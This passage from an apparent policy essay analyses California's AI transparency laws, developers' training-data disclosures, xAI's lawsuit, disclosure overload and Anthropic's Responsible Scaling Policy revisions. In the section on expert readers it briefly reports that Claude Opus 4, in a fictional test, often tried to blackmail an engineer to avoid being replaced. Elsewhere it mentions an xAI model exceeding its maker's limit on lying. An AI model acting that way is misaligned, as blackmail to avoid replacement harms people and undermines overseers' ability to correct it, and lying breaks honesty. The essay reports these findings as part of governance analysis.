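The second item seems to invite advertising. OpenAI added that its systems enhance creativity and advance medical research. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) says that the company's datasets further its mission to build models that unite emotional and raw intelligence. Neither answer explains why the developer chose one dataset over another.

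The statute does not say how much detail a "high-level summary" needs. An earlier version of the bill required a description of each dataset, according to the law firm ECJ. Shen and colleagues trace how legislators weakened the bill as industry groups objected that it was vague and would expose trade secrets. Legislators accepted general ranges for data size and limited the law to generative AI. In *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*, Crowell & Moring found it unclear whether a phrase like "trained on a large corpus of internet text and images" would be enough. ECJ argues that a single summary of all the datasets may conflict with the law's text and purpose, because a bare list of sources does not show who supplied or owned each dataset.

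### How Anthropic's and Google's answers compare

Anthropic's filing is longer than OpenAI's and addresses the twelve items in order. It describes some of the company's methods, such as collecting public web pages with a general-purpose crawler and using software to obscure sensitive data. On other items it is less informative than OpenAI's. Johnston says in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* that Anthropic gives the size of its data as "billions of tokens". Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. Anthropic's statement may be true, since trillions of tokens include billions, but a reader who took it at face value could underestimate the amount by a factor of thousands.

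Anthropic refers readers to each model's system card for the dates when it collected public data. Johnston, who runs the watchdog the Midas Project, checked the card for Claude Opus 4.7 and found no such dates. Johnston also did not find the dates of first use in the card or the filing.

Google posted a brief statement covering all of its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube to Gemini, according to Shen and colleagues. It is as vague as OpenAI's on most points but more direct about personal and consumer information. Google wrote that some of its datasets include "aggregate consumer information and/or personal information". Anthropic wrote that its datasets may include aggregate consumer information "to the extent such information is present" in web content or acquired datasets, which is true of any dataset.

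The test for informative disclosure can show how much a reader learns from each of these two answers. Here a careful firm is one that has checked what its datasets contain. Suppose that 60% of careful firms would still give the conditional answer, on their lawyers' advice, and 40% would say yes directly, while 90% of other firms would give the conditional answer and 10% would say yes. If a reader starts at even odds that a firm is careful, Anthropic's answer lowers that probability to 60/150, or 40%, and Google's raises it to 40/50, or 80%.

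The second figure is probably too favourable to Google. The statute lists personal and aggregate consumer information separately, and readers can't tell from Google's "and/or" which of them it has. A firm may also say yes without checking because that is the safest answer. Shen and colleagues give the example of food companies, which reported sesame in more products after disclosure became compulsory because they were less likely to be penalised for reporting too much than too little. If 40% of firms that had not checked would say yes for that reason, readers would learn nothing from Google's answer.

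### Whether the filings comply

Johnston argues that Anthropic's filing fails both the purpose and the minimum requirements of AB 2013. An AI detector classed the whole filing as machine-written, and the filing's title began with "[DRAFT] ACP". Johnston guessed that "ACP" was a software term, but lawyers often use it to mean "attorney-client privilege", so Anthropic may have posted a draft without removing the privilege marking.

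Johnston gave Claude the text of the statute and asked it to write a policy for an imaginary developer, as vague as possible and based on standard industry practice. The results resembled Anthropic's filing, and some phrases were nearly identical. Johnston does not measure the overlap, but this is a good practical test for boilerplate, because a document that someone could write without knowing anything about the company cannot tell readers much about it.

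The filing also omits sources that the public has learned about elsewhere. In 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey to obtain "all the books in the world" for scanning, and litigation showed that the company had downloaded pirated books from collections such as Books3 and LibGen. Johnston argues that a summary covering models released since 2022 should mention such sources, but still thinks Anthropic's disclosure may be the best among its peers. Shen and colleagues found it the most detailed.

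Lawyers who advise companies read the same filings more favourably. Goodwin, reading "high-level" as applying to each of the twelve items, concluded that OpenAI's and Anthropic's filings appeared designed to satisfy the statute while protecting trade secrets. PYMNTS likewise expected compliance to centre on broad descriptions that follow the statute's wording, in *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). Neither claims that a court has accepted this reading.

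Goodwin's reading is plausible for the sources of the data, where "public web pages" is a summary of a kind, but it does not help much with the dates. A developer can summarize a date by giving a year, as OpenAI did, but one that gives no date has left the item out. If California tests one of these filings in court, missing dates would be easier to prove than vagueness in the rest of the filing.

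### xAI's lawsuit

Elon Musk's company xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued California on 29 December 2025 to block AB 2013 and posted a general disclosure the next day. xAI argued that the law violates the Fifth Amendment by taking the company's trade secrets without compensation, and the First by compelling it to speak. It also called the law unconstitutionally vague. According to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*, xAI said developers could not tell whether naming "the Internet" as a source was enough or whether they had to list particular websites.

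On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) sets out the reasons. xAI's trade secret argument was mostly about AI companies in general, and xAI acknowledged that many of them use overlapping datasets. It did not allege that its own datasets or cleaning methods were distinctive. A company claiming a trade secret has to identify it precisely enough to separate it from what everyone in the field knows, which is awkward for a company that wants to disclose as little as possible.

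The free-speech claim came closer to succeeding. American courts apply "strict scrutiny" to many laws that compel speech, and few laws survive it. They are more lenient about commercial speech, which includes information that helps customers decide what to buy. Bernal thought AB 2013 probably belonged in that category, so California had to show that the law directly advanced a substantial interest and went no further than necessary. Bernal thought at least some consumers could probably learn something useful from information about training data. But the evidence on whether the law went too far was thin, and Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this point. The vagueness claim was premature, and xAI had used "dataset", a word it claimed was unclear, throughout its own complaint.

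xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November. The court had published no decision by 28 November, and developers must still comply in the meantime, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. xAI wants strict scrutiny and says that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals. California replies that the summaries are factual product information, that the law requires only high-level descriptions, and that xAI has still not identified a secret it would have to publish. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information ends.

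A group of scholars and nonprofits supports California. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) compares the summaries to ingredient labels and argues for the test from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case, instead of Bernal's stricter one. The *Zauderer* test applies when the government compels a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information.

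Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, points out that if California's attorney general treats OpenAI's and Anthropic's general filings as sufficient, xAI will struggle to show that compliance would force it to reveal any valuable secret. The state can therefore defend the law by accepting vague summaries, but these do little for the consumers whose interests justify the law. As of January, the attorney general had neither issued guidance nor begun enforcement.

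The lawsuit does not show that lawmakers must settle for vague disclosures. A law that lists exact facts gives companies less reason to complain of vagueness, and under *Zauderer* the state can compel facts more easily than opinions. The Ninth Circuit's treatment of California's climate disclosure laws is consistent with this. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the court let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked it from requiring reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. If the judges reason similarly about AI, a state could more safely demand countable facts about a company's data than a description of the data's dangers. More detail makes a law more likely to take a real trade secret, so a precise law also needs a way to protect secrets.

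### Three gaps between disclosure and its goals

Even a candid AB 2013 summary would leave many readers without the information they want. Shen and colleagues use the term "specification gap" for the distance between a law's goals and the facts it requires companies to disclose. They match 14 goals to the least disclosure that would serve each one. A written description is enough for some goals, but others require access to the data. The most limited form is "membership access", which lets someone submit a document and learn whether the training data contains it. The table shows two of the goals.

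| Goal | Minimum disclosure | Does AB 2013 require it? | Can individual users verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose an AI product that does not use personal data | A statement of whether the data includes personal information | Yes | No, they lack the tools for a thorough test |
| Learn whether a model's training data included one's own name and likeness | Membership access | No | Partly: they can see whether the model reveals the information, but cannot rule out that the developer used it |

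Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on one of their drawings. A good summary might name a source and a collection period, which would give the illustrator somewhere to look. But AB 2013 does not expressly require a searchable list of works, so the illustrator could not tell from the summary alone.

The "enforcement gap" is the difference between what a law requires and what anyone enforces. Advocates of AI transparency often cite nutrition labels as a model, but Shen and colleagues point out that these labels have had the same gap. In random samples in 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Between 1998 and 2008, the agency won only two court injunctions over misleading labels, and it eventually stopped random sampling.

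AB 2013 is even weaker, because it names no agency to enforce it and sets no standard format, though California's Justice Department has requested money to monitor compliance, according to Popular AI. Private lawsuits are unlikely to replace public enforcement, since a claimant would have to show a financial loss from the missing disclosure, not just from the developer's use of their work. Outsiders also can't reliably check a summary by questioning the model, because a model can be trained on a text without ever repeating it, and can sometimes reproduce a passage that its training data did not contain word for word.

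The "impact gap" lies between publishing information and changing what companies do. Customers can put pressure on a developer only if they have an alternative. If every capable model trains on most of the internet, learning that one model's training data may include copyrighted work does not help anyone choose. Companies can also relabel their datasets instead of using less sensitive data. This part of the argument rests mainly on analogies with food labels and home loans, because AB 2013 had only just taken effect when Shen and colleagues wrote. They recommend giving each disclosure a clear goal and a common format. The EU has attempted the latter with its training-data template. They also recommend designing disclosures for journalists and researchers who can interpret them for others.

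A developer could also answer all twelve items fully and still leave out information that matters for safety. Johnston complains that the law requires developers to disclose when they first used the data, but not whether it includes information about biological weapons or what they did to filter that out. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, by CAIDP, a nonprofit that supports the law, says removing such data is probably the best safeguard against misuse for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

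### Trade secrets and copyright claims

Developers object that more detail would give away their methods. This worry is reasonable for some facts, such as the proportions in which a company mixes its sources or the way it filters them, but much weaker for others. Rivals would learn little from knowing whether a dataset contains personal information or whether the developer paid for it. OpenAI (*Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra*, 2026) and xAI (*Public Summary of Training Content Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0*, 2026) also both publish summaries under the EU's template.

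AB 2013 handles real secrets badly because it doesn't exempt them. A developer can protect a secret only by making the summary vague, and readers cannot tell which answers are vague for that reason. Under SB 53, companies must describe what they redact, so readers at least know that something is missing. Secrets in older datasets may deserve more protection than those in new ones. Sokhansanj notes that applying AB 2013 to models released before its enactment could strengthen a takings claim, since their developers could not have known they would have to disclose anything.

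The fear of copyright suits is harder to answer. In December 2025 OpenAI's copyright policy counsel, Mark Gray, urged California legislators not to make developers tell copyright holders whether their works were in the training data, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025). A frank summary could supply evidence for a lawsuit, so companies will resist writing one. But the risk varies by company. Mondaq notes that Anthropic settled with the authors who sued it, even though it had won on whether training on books was fair use, because it remained exposed over how it had acquired them. A developer that bought its books has less to lose by saying so than one that pirated them, and this difference would make the statement informative. But even a developer that paid may prefer vague wording while courts are deciding what counts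 as fair use, since it cannot be sure which admissions will turn out to be expensive.

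## Disclosing more than anyone can read

A company can answer every item in a disclosure law specifically and truthfully and still leave its readers uninformed, if the answers run to hundreds of pages and nobody finds the one that matters. Some companies create this disclosure overload on purpose, to hide a bad fact among harmless ones. Others have nothing in particular to hide but report everything, because they can be penalized for omitting information but not for including too much. Heavier penalties for omissions do not stop the first kind of company, which has omitted nothing, and they encourage the second to report even more.

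### Hiding a low number in a long sum

A long report may simply describe a complicated business, so it is hard to prove from a company's documents that it buried something. Jin, Luca and Martin (2018), in *Complex Disclosure*, avoided this problem with a laboratory game in which the information was too simple to need a complicated report. They had 294 people play 30 rounds in random pairs. In each round a computer showed the sender a secret number from 1 to 10. The sender had to report it truthfully but could choose the form: either the number itself or a string of up to 20 numbers that added up to it. The receiver then had a minute to work out the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses and senders earned more for high ones, and both sides knew this.

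In theory, senders should gain nothing from long sums. A sender with a 10 would report it plainly, so receivers would assume that anyone using a long sum had a lower number. A sender with a 9 would then want to report plainly too, and so on down, until only senders with a 1 had any reason to use a long sum.

The players behaved differently. Senders with a 1 or a 2 used at least 15 numbers more than 72% of the time, while senders with a 9 or a 10 mostly used five or fewer. This helped senders with low numbers, because receivers overestimated a 1 by about 1.2 on average and a 2 by about 0.9. The receivers still made this mistake in the later rounds, even though they learned the true number after every round.

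The receivers seem to have known that long reports usually meant low numbers. When the experimenters asked them afterwards for the average number behind the longest reports, they said about 2.5. The true average was 3.6, and during the game they had guessed 4.2. Overconfidence partly explains why they guessed too high, since about a third of players overestimated their own score on an arithmetic test. A receiver who hurriedly adds up a long sum and gets 7 should suspect a mistake, because senders rarely hide a 7, but a receiver who trusts their own arithmetic will guess 7 anyway.

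Adding up numbers for a few dollars is very different from reading a safety report, and the evidence on real companies is mixed. *The information content of 10‐K file size change*, a study of American annual reports, found a pattern broadly consistent with managers using length to obscure bad news. But *Strategic complexity in disclosure* lists about as many studies in which managers added complexity to give more precise information as studies in which they added it to confuse readers.

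### Reporting everything to stay safe

The U.S. Supreme Court tried to discourage defensive over-disclosure in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). A shareholder had complained that a document asking for votes on a takeover left out facts about the buyer's control of the company. The appeals court treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this standard was too low, because managers who feared liability might "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information." It required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important.

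The Court predicted how managers would behave but cited no evidence that they already behaved that way. Banks have since provided some. American banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). The government fines banks that fail to report money laundering but not banks that report innocent customers. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models how a bank responds to these incentives.

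Suppose 100 of a bank's 10,000 transfers are money laundering, and its checks correctly classify 90% of the laundering transfers and 90% of the innocent ones. The checks flag 90 laundering transfers and 990 innocent ones. If the bank reports only those 1,080, one report in 12 is right. If it reports all 10,000, one in 100 is right, and investigators learn nothing about where to look.

The bank will report an unflagged transfer when the fine it expects for staying silent exceeds the cost of filing. So there is a limit to how large a fine can usefully be:

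largest useful fine = cost of a report ÷ (chance that an unflagged transfer is laundering × chance that the government finds out)

In the example, 10 of the 8,920 unflagged transfers are laundering. If a report costs $50 to file and the government would discover one in ten of those cases, the largest useful fine is $446,000. If the fine is higher, the bank does best to report everything. The figures are invented, but the formula implies that when a crime becomes more harmful and the government investigates it harder, the chance of discovery rises and the largest useful fine *falls*. Takáts suggests smaller fines, or a fee for each report so that excess reports cost the bank money.

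American data up to 2004 fit the model. FinCEN's fines for neglecting these reports rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. By 2004, banks' filings were growing by about 45,000 a year, compared with 20,000 a year in the late 1990s, yet prosecutions for money laundering had peaked in 1999. This is only suggestive, because prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) has a better design and is evidence against the model. It compared Italian banks' filings before and after inspections, and found that inspected banks filed more reports, including more high-quality ones.

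American institutions filed more than 4.1 million suspicious-activity reports in 2025, a record, according to Thomson Reuters. The IRS says that the main subject had such a report on file in nearly 80% of its criminal investigations that year, but only 11.7% of the investigations started from a filing under the bank-reporting law. The reports are apparently more useful for looking up suspects investigators have already identified than for alerting them to new cases.

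Over-reporting can also change the thing a company reports on, as with the sesame labels that Shen and colleagues cite. Since January 2023, American food labels have had to declare sesame as a major allergen. Some bakeries and restaurant chains found it cheaper to add a little sesame flour and declare it than to keep stray seeds off their production lines. Their labels were accurate, but people with the allergy lost foods they had been eating safely. In June 2024, the Food and Drug Administration warned another company, Bimbo Bakeries, about listing allergens its products did not contain, one of the few cases of a regulator objecting to too much disclosure.

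California's SB 53 gives developers the same incentive to over-report incidents. A large developer can be penalized for failing to report an incident, but not for reporting a trivial one. A flood of reports is unlikely for now, because the law defines incidents narrowly and there are few frontier developers. It becomes more likely if legislators both widen the definition to cover events like OpenAI's July intrusion and raise the penalties.

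### Longer annual reports and inattentive investors

Troy Paredes, a law professor who later became a commissioner at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), turned the Court's worry into a general criticism of securities law. In *Blinded by the Light*, Paredes (2003) argued that the law focuses almost entirely on getting companies to disclose information, though disclosure also depends on readers using it. Psychologists had found that people with too much information to process use cruder ways of deciding, so they may make worse choices than they would with less. Paredes was cautious about the remedy because it was unclear whether professional analysts were overloaded too, or which disclosures to cut when different readers need different facts.

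Even so, by 2017 an SEC chair, other commissioners and members of Congress had cited information overload as a reason to rethink disclosure rules, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Can Technology Solve Information Overload and Complexity in Securities Disclosure?* (2017).

Annual reports have become longer. Dyer and colleagues, who traced the spread of boilerplate in these reports, studied 10,452 companies and found that the median report grew from 23,000 words in 1996 to nearly 50,000 in 2013, which would take more than three hours to read at 250 words a minute. New disclosure requirements explained most of the growth, while changes in the companies' size, complexity, exposure to lawsuits and other characteristics did not explain it. Companies to which a new requirement hardly applied also wrote more, often in stock wording. That looks more like defensive reporting than an attempt to bury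 information, though Dyer and colleagues take no position on whether the extra length was harmful.

Cohen and colleagues' study of reworded reports provides the best evidence that investors miss things in these reports. In one example, the medical products company Baxter warned in its annual report for 2008 of possible "additional charges" related to its Colleague infusion pump. The next report, filed in February 2010, changed this to "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments," but the share price did not react. About two months later the *New York Times* reported that regulators were tightening the rules on such pumps, and then that Baxter was recalling the Colleague. The shares fell by more than 20% in the two weeks around those articles.

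The same thing happened across the market from 1995 to 2014. Share prices did not react on average when companies filed reworded reports. Over the following year, those shares lagged by 0.34% to 0.58% a month for changes anywhere in the report and by 1.88% a month for changes to the risk factors alone.

This is better evidence of inattention than of overload. The effect remained when Cohen and colleagues controlled for report length, so investors were missing changes in short reports too. They may not have looked at the reports at all. Another study the paper cites found that people downloaded the average company's annual report from the SEC's website only about 28 times right after filing, although some investors would have read it through other services.

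### Does mandated disclosure work at all?

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think mandated disclosure mostly does not work. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) argues that people facing an unfamiliar decision, such as choosing a mortgage or a treatment, do not read the disclosures, do not understand them if they do, and seldom choose better as a result. Each disclosure also competes for attention with all the others a person receives. Lawmakers keep adding more because disclosure costs the government little and offends almost nobody. Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that simpler forms would help much, because the decisions themselves are complicated. In *Information Overload and Mandatory Securities Regulation Disclosure* (The Regulatory Review, 2015), Paredes called the book excellent but still held that the right information improves decisions.

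Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil had already offered a less sweeping view in *Full Disclosure* (2007), which examined 18 transparency policies. They agreed that many such policies fail, sometimes because companies find loopholes. Under the ones that work, people get a fact when they can act on it, in a form that fits how they already make decisions, and the company notices when they act. For example, Los Angeles County has made restaurants post a hygiene grade in the window since 1998. Diners can easily understand a letter grade, and a restaurant with a C can see customers leave because of it.

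Even here, the evidence that the grades made anyone healthier is now weak. In 2003 Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that the grades had cut hospital admissions for food poisoning by about 20%. In 2019 Daniel Ho and colleagues reanalysed the data and attributed the drop to the end of a salmonella outbreak in southern California. The grades may still have changed where people ate.

How far Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism applies to an AI law depends on whom the law is meant to inform. It applies fully to AB 2013 if that law is meant to help ordinary people choose a chatbot. It applies less to SB 53, whose transparency reports mainly serve regulators, researchers and journalists. These readers know what they are looking for, and an attorney general can act on what they find. By Fung, Graham and Weil's standard, they are a promising audience if any of them have time to read the reports.

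### The length of AI transparency reports

AI transparency reports vary widely in length, and SB 53 sets no maximum. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, from May 2025, was about 120 pages long. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) has roughly 10,000 words, about a fifth the length of the median annual report in 2013.

The most important finding in OpenAI's card is in the third paragraph of the introduction. OpenAI is treating a model as "High" capability in cybersecurity for the first time, because it cannot rule out that the model has reached that level. The evidence is harder to find and interpret. The first table of results covers harmful content in conversations, which OpenAI says is a poor guide to the real-world risk of a coding model. The cybersecurity tests come after sections on sandboxing, accidental deletion of data and four biology tests.

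The new classification is based on the model being the first to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its cybersecurity tests. Someone who read only some of those results could easily conclude that little had changed, because the model only matched its predecessor on a set of professional hacking puzzles and scored 90% against 87% on a test of attacking web applications. Nothing here suggests that OpenAI was hiding anything. But even in a fairly short report, a reader has to put several passages together to understand the main finding, and that gets harder at 120 pages.

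### Expert readers and AI tools

Defenders of long reports can argue that most people don't need to read them, because experts will read them and pass on what matters. For example, Anthropic reported well into the Claude 4 system card that, in a fictional test scenario, Claude Opus 4 often tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Technology reporters published the finding on the day of release.

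Anthropic was a famous company releasing its best model, though, and experts are less reliable when a company gets less attention. Zhang, in *Information Overload*, found that financial analysts' forecasts became less accurate as companies filed more documents with the SEC, particularly for small companies. Skilled readers may also ignore a disclosure because they expect others not to understand it. In laboratory experiments that rewarded people for matching what others did, Qu, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Inattention and Disclosure Complexity*, found that people who could understand a disclosure were less likely to analyse it when they thought the others could not. Investors often have a similar incentive, since a share is worth what other people will pay for it. Safety researchers mostly do not, and journalists gain by finding what everyone else has missed.

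A current AI model can go through 120 pages in seconds, list every test result and compare the document with last year's. This should make it much harder to bury information, but only if people use the tools. Investors who missed Baxter's new wording could have found it with the "compare documents" command in Microsoft Word, which Cohen and colleagues used to measure how much annual reports change. Companies can also use AI to write more. Thomson Reuters expects AI agents to cause a surge in banks' suspicious-activity reports, with a risk of more noise.

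No reading tool can recover a fact that the company left out. In the invented disclosure, virologists got usable answers to 11 of 40 questions, and a tool would find that score wherever it appeared in a report of any length. If the company had not said how long the virologists worked, a tool could point out the gap, at least if its user knew to ask, but it could not supply the number of weeks. If the company had never hired virologists, there would be no score. So as long reports get easier to read, burying a bad result works less well, and a company that wants to avoid publishing one has more reason to choose tests that will not produce it.

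## Companies that write the standards they are judged by

SB 53 lets a large developer decide, in its frontier AI framework, which tests to run and how dangerous a model may become before the developer has to hold it back. The law then requires the developer to follow its framework. A company that worries about publishing a bad result can therefore write a framework that promises very little that a result could contradict.

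### How a company's plan becomes a legal duty

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), reproduced in the legal database AGORA, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework describing how the developer approaches ten topics. These include its thresholds for deciding that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, its protection of unreleased models from theft, and the risks from using its models internally.

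The ten topics work more like headings than requirements. A developer must describe how it sets thresholds, but the law does not set a threshold or require a number. The developer must also describe its approach to using outside assessors, but a company that seldom uses them could probably just write that. The statute's definition of a framework is slightly more demanding, because it refers to documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks. A document with no safeguards might not meet that definition, but one that promised "appropriate" safeguards probably would.

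The developer must review its framework every year and can change it at any time. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The law doesn't require the justification to be good, or the new version to be as protective as the old. It also doesn't clearly require the developer to publish a change before acting on it. On one reading, a developer could relax a limit on Monday, release a model that exceeds the old limit on Tuesday, and publish the relaxed limit three weeks later. The transparency report due on Tuesday would reveal some of this, since it must summarize the risk assessments made under the framework.

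SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million applies to each breach of a company's framework. The law's good-faith exception covers misleading statements but not a failure to follow the framework.

### Why a bigger fine can lead to weaker promises

Suppose a company is choosing between two frameworks. The strict one contains numerical limits and deadlines, and the company thinks it has a 20% chance of breaking one of them in a given year. In the thin one, the company mostly promises to exercise judgment, and the chance of a breach is 1%. The attorney general catches half of all breaches. These figures are invented, but the result does not depend much on them.

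| | Strict framework | Thin framework | Saving from the thin one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a breach | 20% | 1% | |
| Chance of a fine | 10% | 0.5% | |
| Expected cost of a $1 million fine | $100,000 | $5,000 | $95,000 |
| Expected cost of a $1 billion fine | $100 million | $5 million | $95 million |

A company with revenue above $500 million would barely notice the $95,000 saving. But if legislators raised the fine from $1 million to $1 billion, the company's lawyers could save it $95 million by rewriting the document. Better enforcement would also increase the saving, which would double if the attorney general caught every breach.

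A large fine also makes a company work harder to keep promises it has already made, a benefit the table leaves out. Suppose the threat of a $1 billion fine led the company to cut its chance of breaking the strict framework from 20% to 5%. Its expected fine would fall to $25 million, which is still five times the expected fine under the thin framework. So a bigger fine encourages companies to keep their promises, but also to promise less. Legislators can get the first effect without the second only if they also set a minimum for what a framework must promise.

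Reputation pushes companies towards stricter frameworks, because customers, employees and politicians may prefer a developer that makes firm promises. If that goodwill were worth $10 million a year, the company in the example would choose the strict framework under a $1 million fine and the thin one under a $1 billion fine.

Reputation clearly has some influence. By December 2025, before SB 53 took effect, twelve companies had published frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, which evaluates AI models. All twelve described safeguards for released models, but only eight set conditions for halting development, and only seven addressed elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability in tests. Precise promises can also lead to the most visible embarrassments, as when xAI released a coding model that exceeded the company's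 own numerical limit on lying.

A company can publish two documents and put its firmer promises in the one the law does not enforce, to try to improve its reputation without the legal risk.

### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. If a model reached a certain level of capability, the policy committed Anthropic to having matching safeguards in place or pausing. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it mentioned the policy as an example of the practices the law would formalize.

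On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It had written a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, instead of submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy as its legal framework. Anthropic said the new document would serve for SB 53 and other regulations, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company considered best practice, even where that went beyond the law.

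The table compares the compliance framework, as Anthropic and its critics describe it, with the next version of the voluntary policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

| | Frontier Compliance Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Legal framework for SB 53 | Voluntary |
| Risks covered | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage and loss of control | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage; automated research |
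| What counts as catastrophic | Definitions in laws such as SB 53 | The most severe harms, such as threats to human existence |
| Safeguards | Tiers of risk and an approach to mitigation, with nothing binding according to Gallagher | Existing protections against chemical and biological misuse stay at least as strong; many other goals are "not hard commitments" |
| Reporting | How Anthropic assesses risks and responds to incidents | A report on overall risk every three to six months |

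The legal document covers more kinds of risk, but the voluntary one contains more promises that an outsider could check. The difference was greater in December, when the voluntary policy still included the commitment to pause.

Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, calls the compliance framework "significantly thinner" and says Anthropic treats the law as an exercise in minimizing its commitments. If Gallagher is right, an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to follow.

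Anthropic gives a more ordinary reason for having two documents. It wants the Responsible Scaling Policy to concentrate on the risks it considers most important, without expanding to meet every legal obligation. That is sensible, since California, New York and the EU define the risks and duties somewhat differently. But it doesn't explain why the legal document should contain fewer firm promises, because Anthropic could have copied its main safeguards into both. Whatever Anthropic's motives were, we would expect this arrangement from a company that cares about its reputation and takes legal advice, based on the example above.

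Calling a policy voluntary also may not keep it outside SB 53. A policy for managing threats to human existence is, on its face, a documented protocol for managing risks of more than 50 deaths, so California could argue that the Responsible Scaling Policy meets the statute's definition of a framework and that Anthropic must comply with it. Anthropic could answer that the law refers only to the one framework that a developer chooses and publishes to comply with it. Anthropic states in a footnote to version 3.0 of the policy that it does not use "catastrophic risk" in any statutory sense and that it addresses SB 53's definition elsewhere. Even if Anthropic is right, SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, including in a voluntary policy.

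### What Anthropic changed in version 3.0

In December Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies could not quietly abandon their safety commitments as competition intensified. On 24 February 2026 it publicly dropped one of its own, the commitment to pause, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It also moved some of its most demanding safeguards, such as security strong enough to stop most state-backed hackers from stealing a model, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

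*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) explains the reasons. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the new version at Anthropic, writes that the company's leadership saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next capability thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the matching safeguards ready by then without pausing or something close to it, so declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have been extremely damaging to the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic gave in to this pressure, but he wanted to remove it.

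This is good evidence for the incentive in the example, because it comes from someone who was defending the company. It also shows that a promise can distort a company's judgment even without a fine, because admitting a dangerous capability would have triggered the pause Anthropic had imposed on itself.

Suppose a company would declare 95% of its safe models to be below a threshold and, under heavy pressure, 60% of its dangerous ones too. A reader who starts at even odds should respond to such a declaration by putting the chance that the model is safe at 95/155, or about 61%. If removing the pressure cut the 60% to 20%, the chance would rise to 95/115, or about 83%. The numbers are again invented, but this is essentially Karnofsky's argument for the new risk reports, which are supposed to describe the level of risk without triggering a pause. The drawback is that a company can now admit to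 a serious risk and carry on, so readers may learn more from the admission but have less reason to expect it to lead to anything.

Anthropic could instead have kept the old promise on paper, because it had never fully defined the safeguards for its higher levels. In announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it could have defined them so that compliance was easy, but said this would undermine the policy's spirit. Dropping the promise openly was more honest than this kind of creative compliance with its own rules.

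Critics object that Anthropic should not have been free to drop it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a matter of trust, because the company had gone back on earlier commitments. Karnofsky replies that the policy always allowed revisions, but accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI governance institute GovAI, point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors went ahead without equivalent ones. They disliked the new version at first, but warmed to it because Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised more information about models it uses internally. They still worry that Anthropic mostly grades its own work, and that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the extra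 reporting.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July, was the policy's fourth revision in under five months. Some changes added oversight. For example, Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's changelog.

Another change altered the more serious threshold for chemical and biological weapons. In version 3.0, it applied to models that could "significantly help" capable groups develop weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. By version 3.4, it applied to models that could replace scarce experts, of whom there might be a few hundred in the world, through the whole process of designing and deploying a weapon about as destructive as COVID-19 or worse. The new wording is clearer about the help a model must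 provide and seems to require more of it, but it also covers somewhat less destructive weapons. An outsider would need to know how close Anthropic's models were to the old threshold to judge whether this was a clarification or a retreat.

### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

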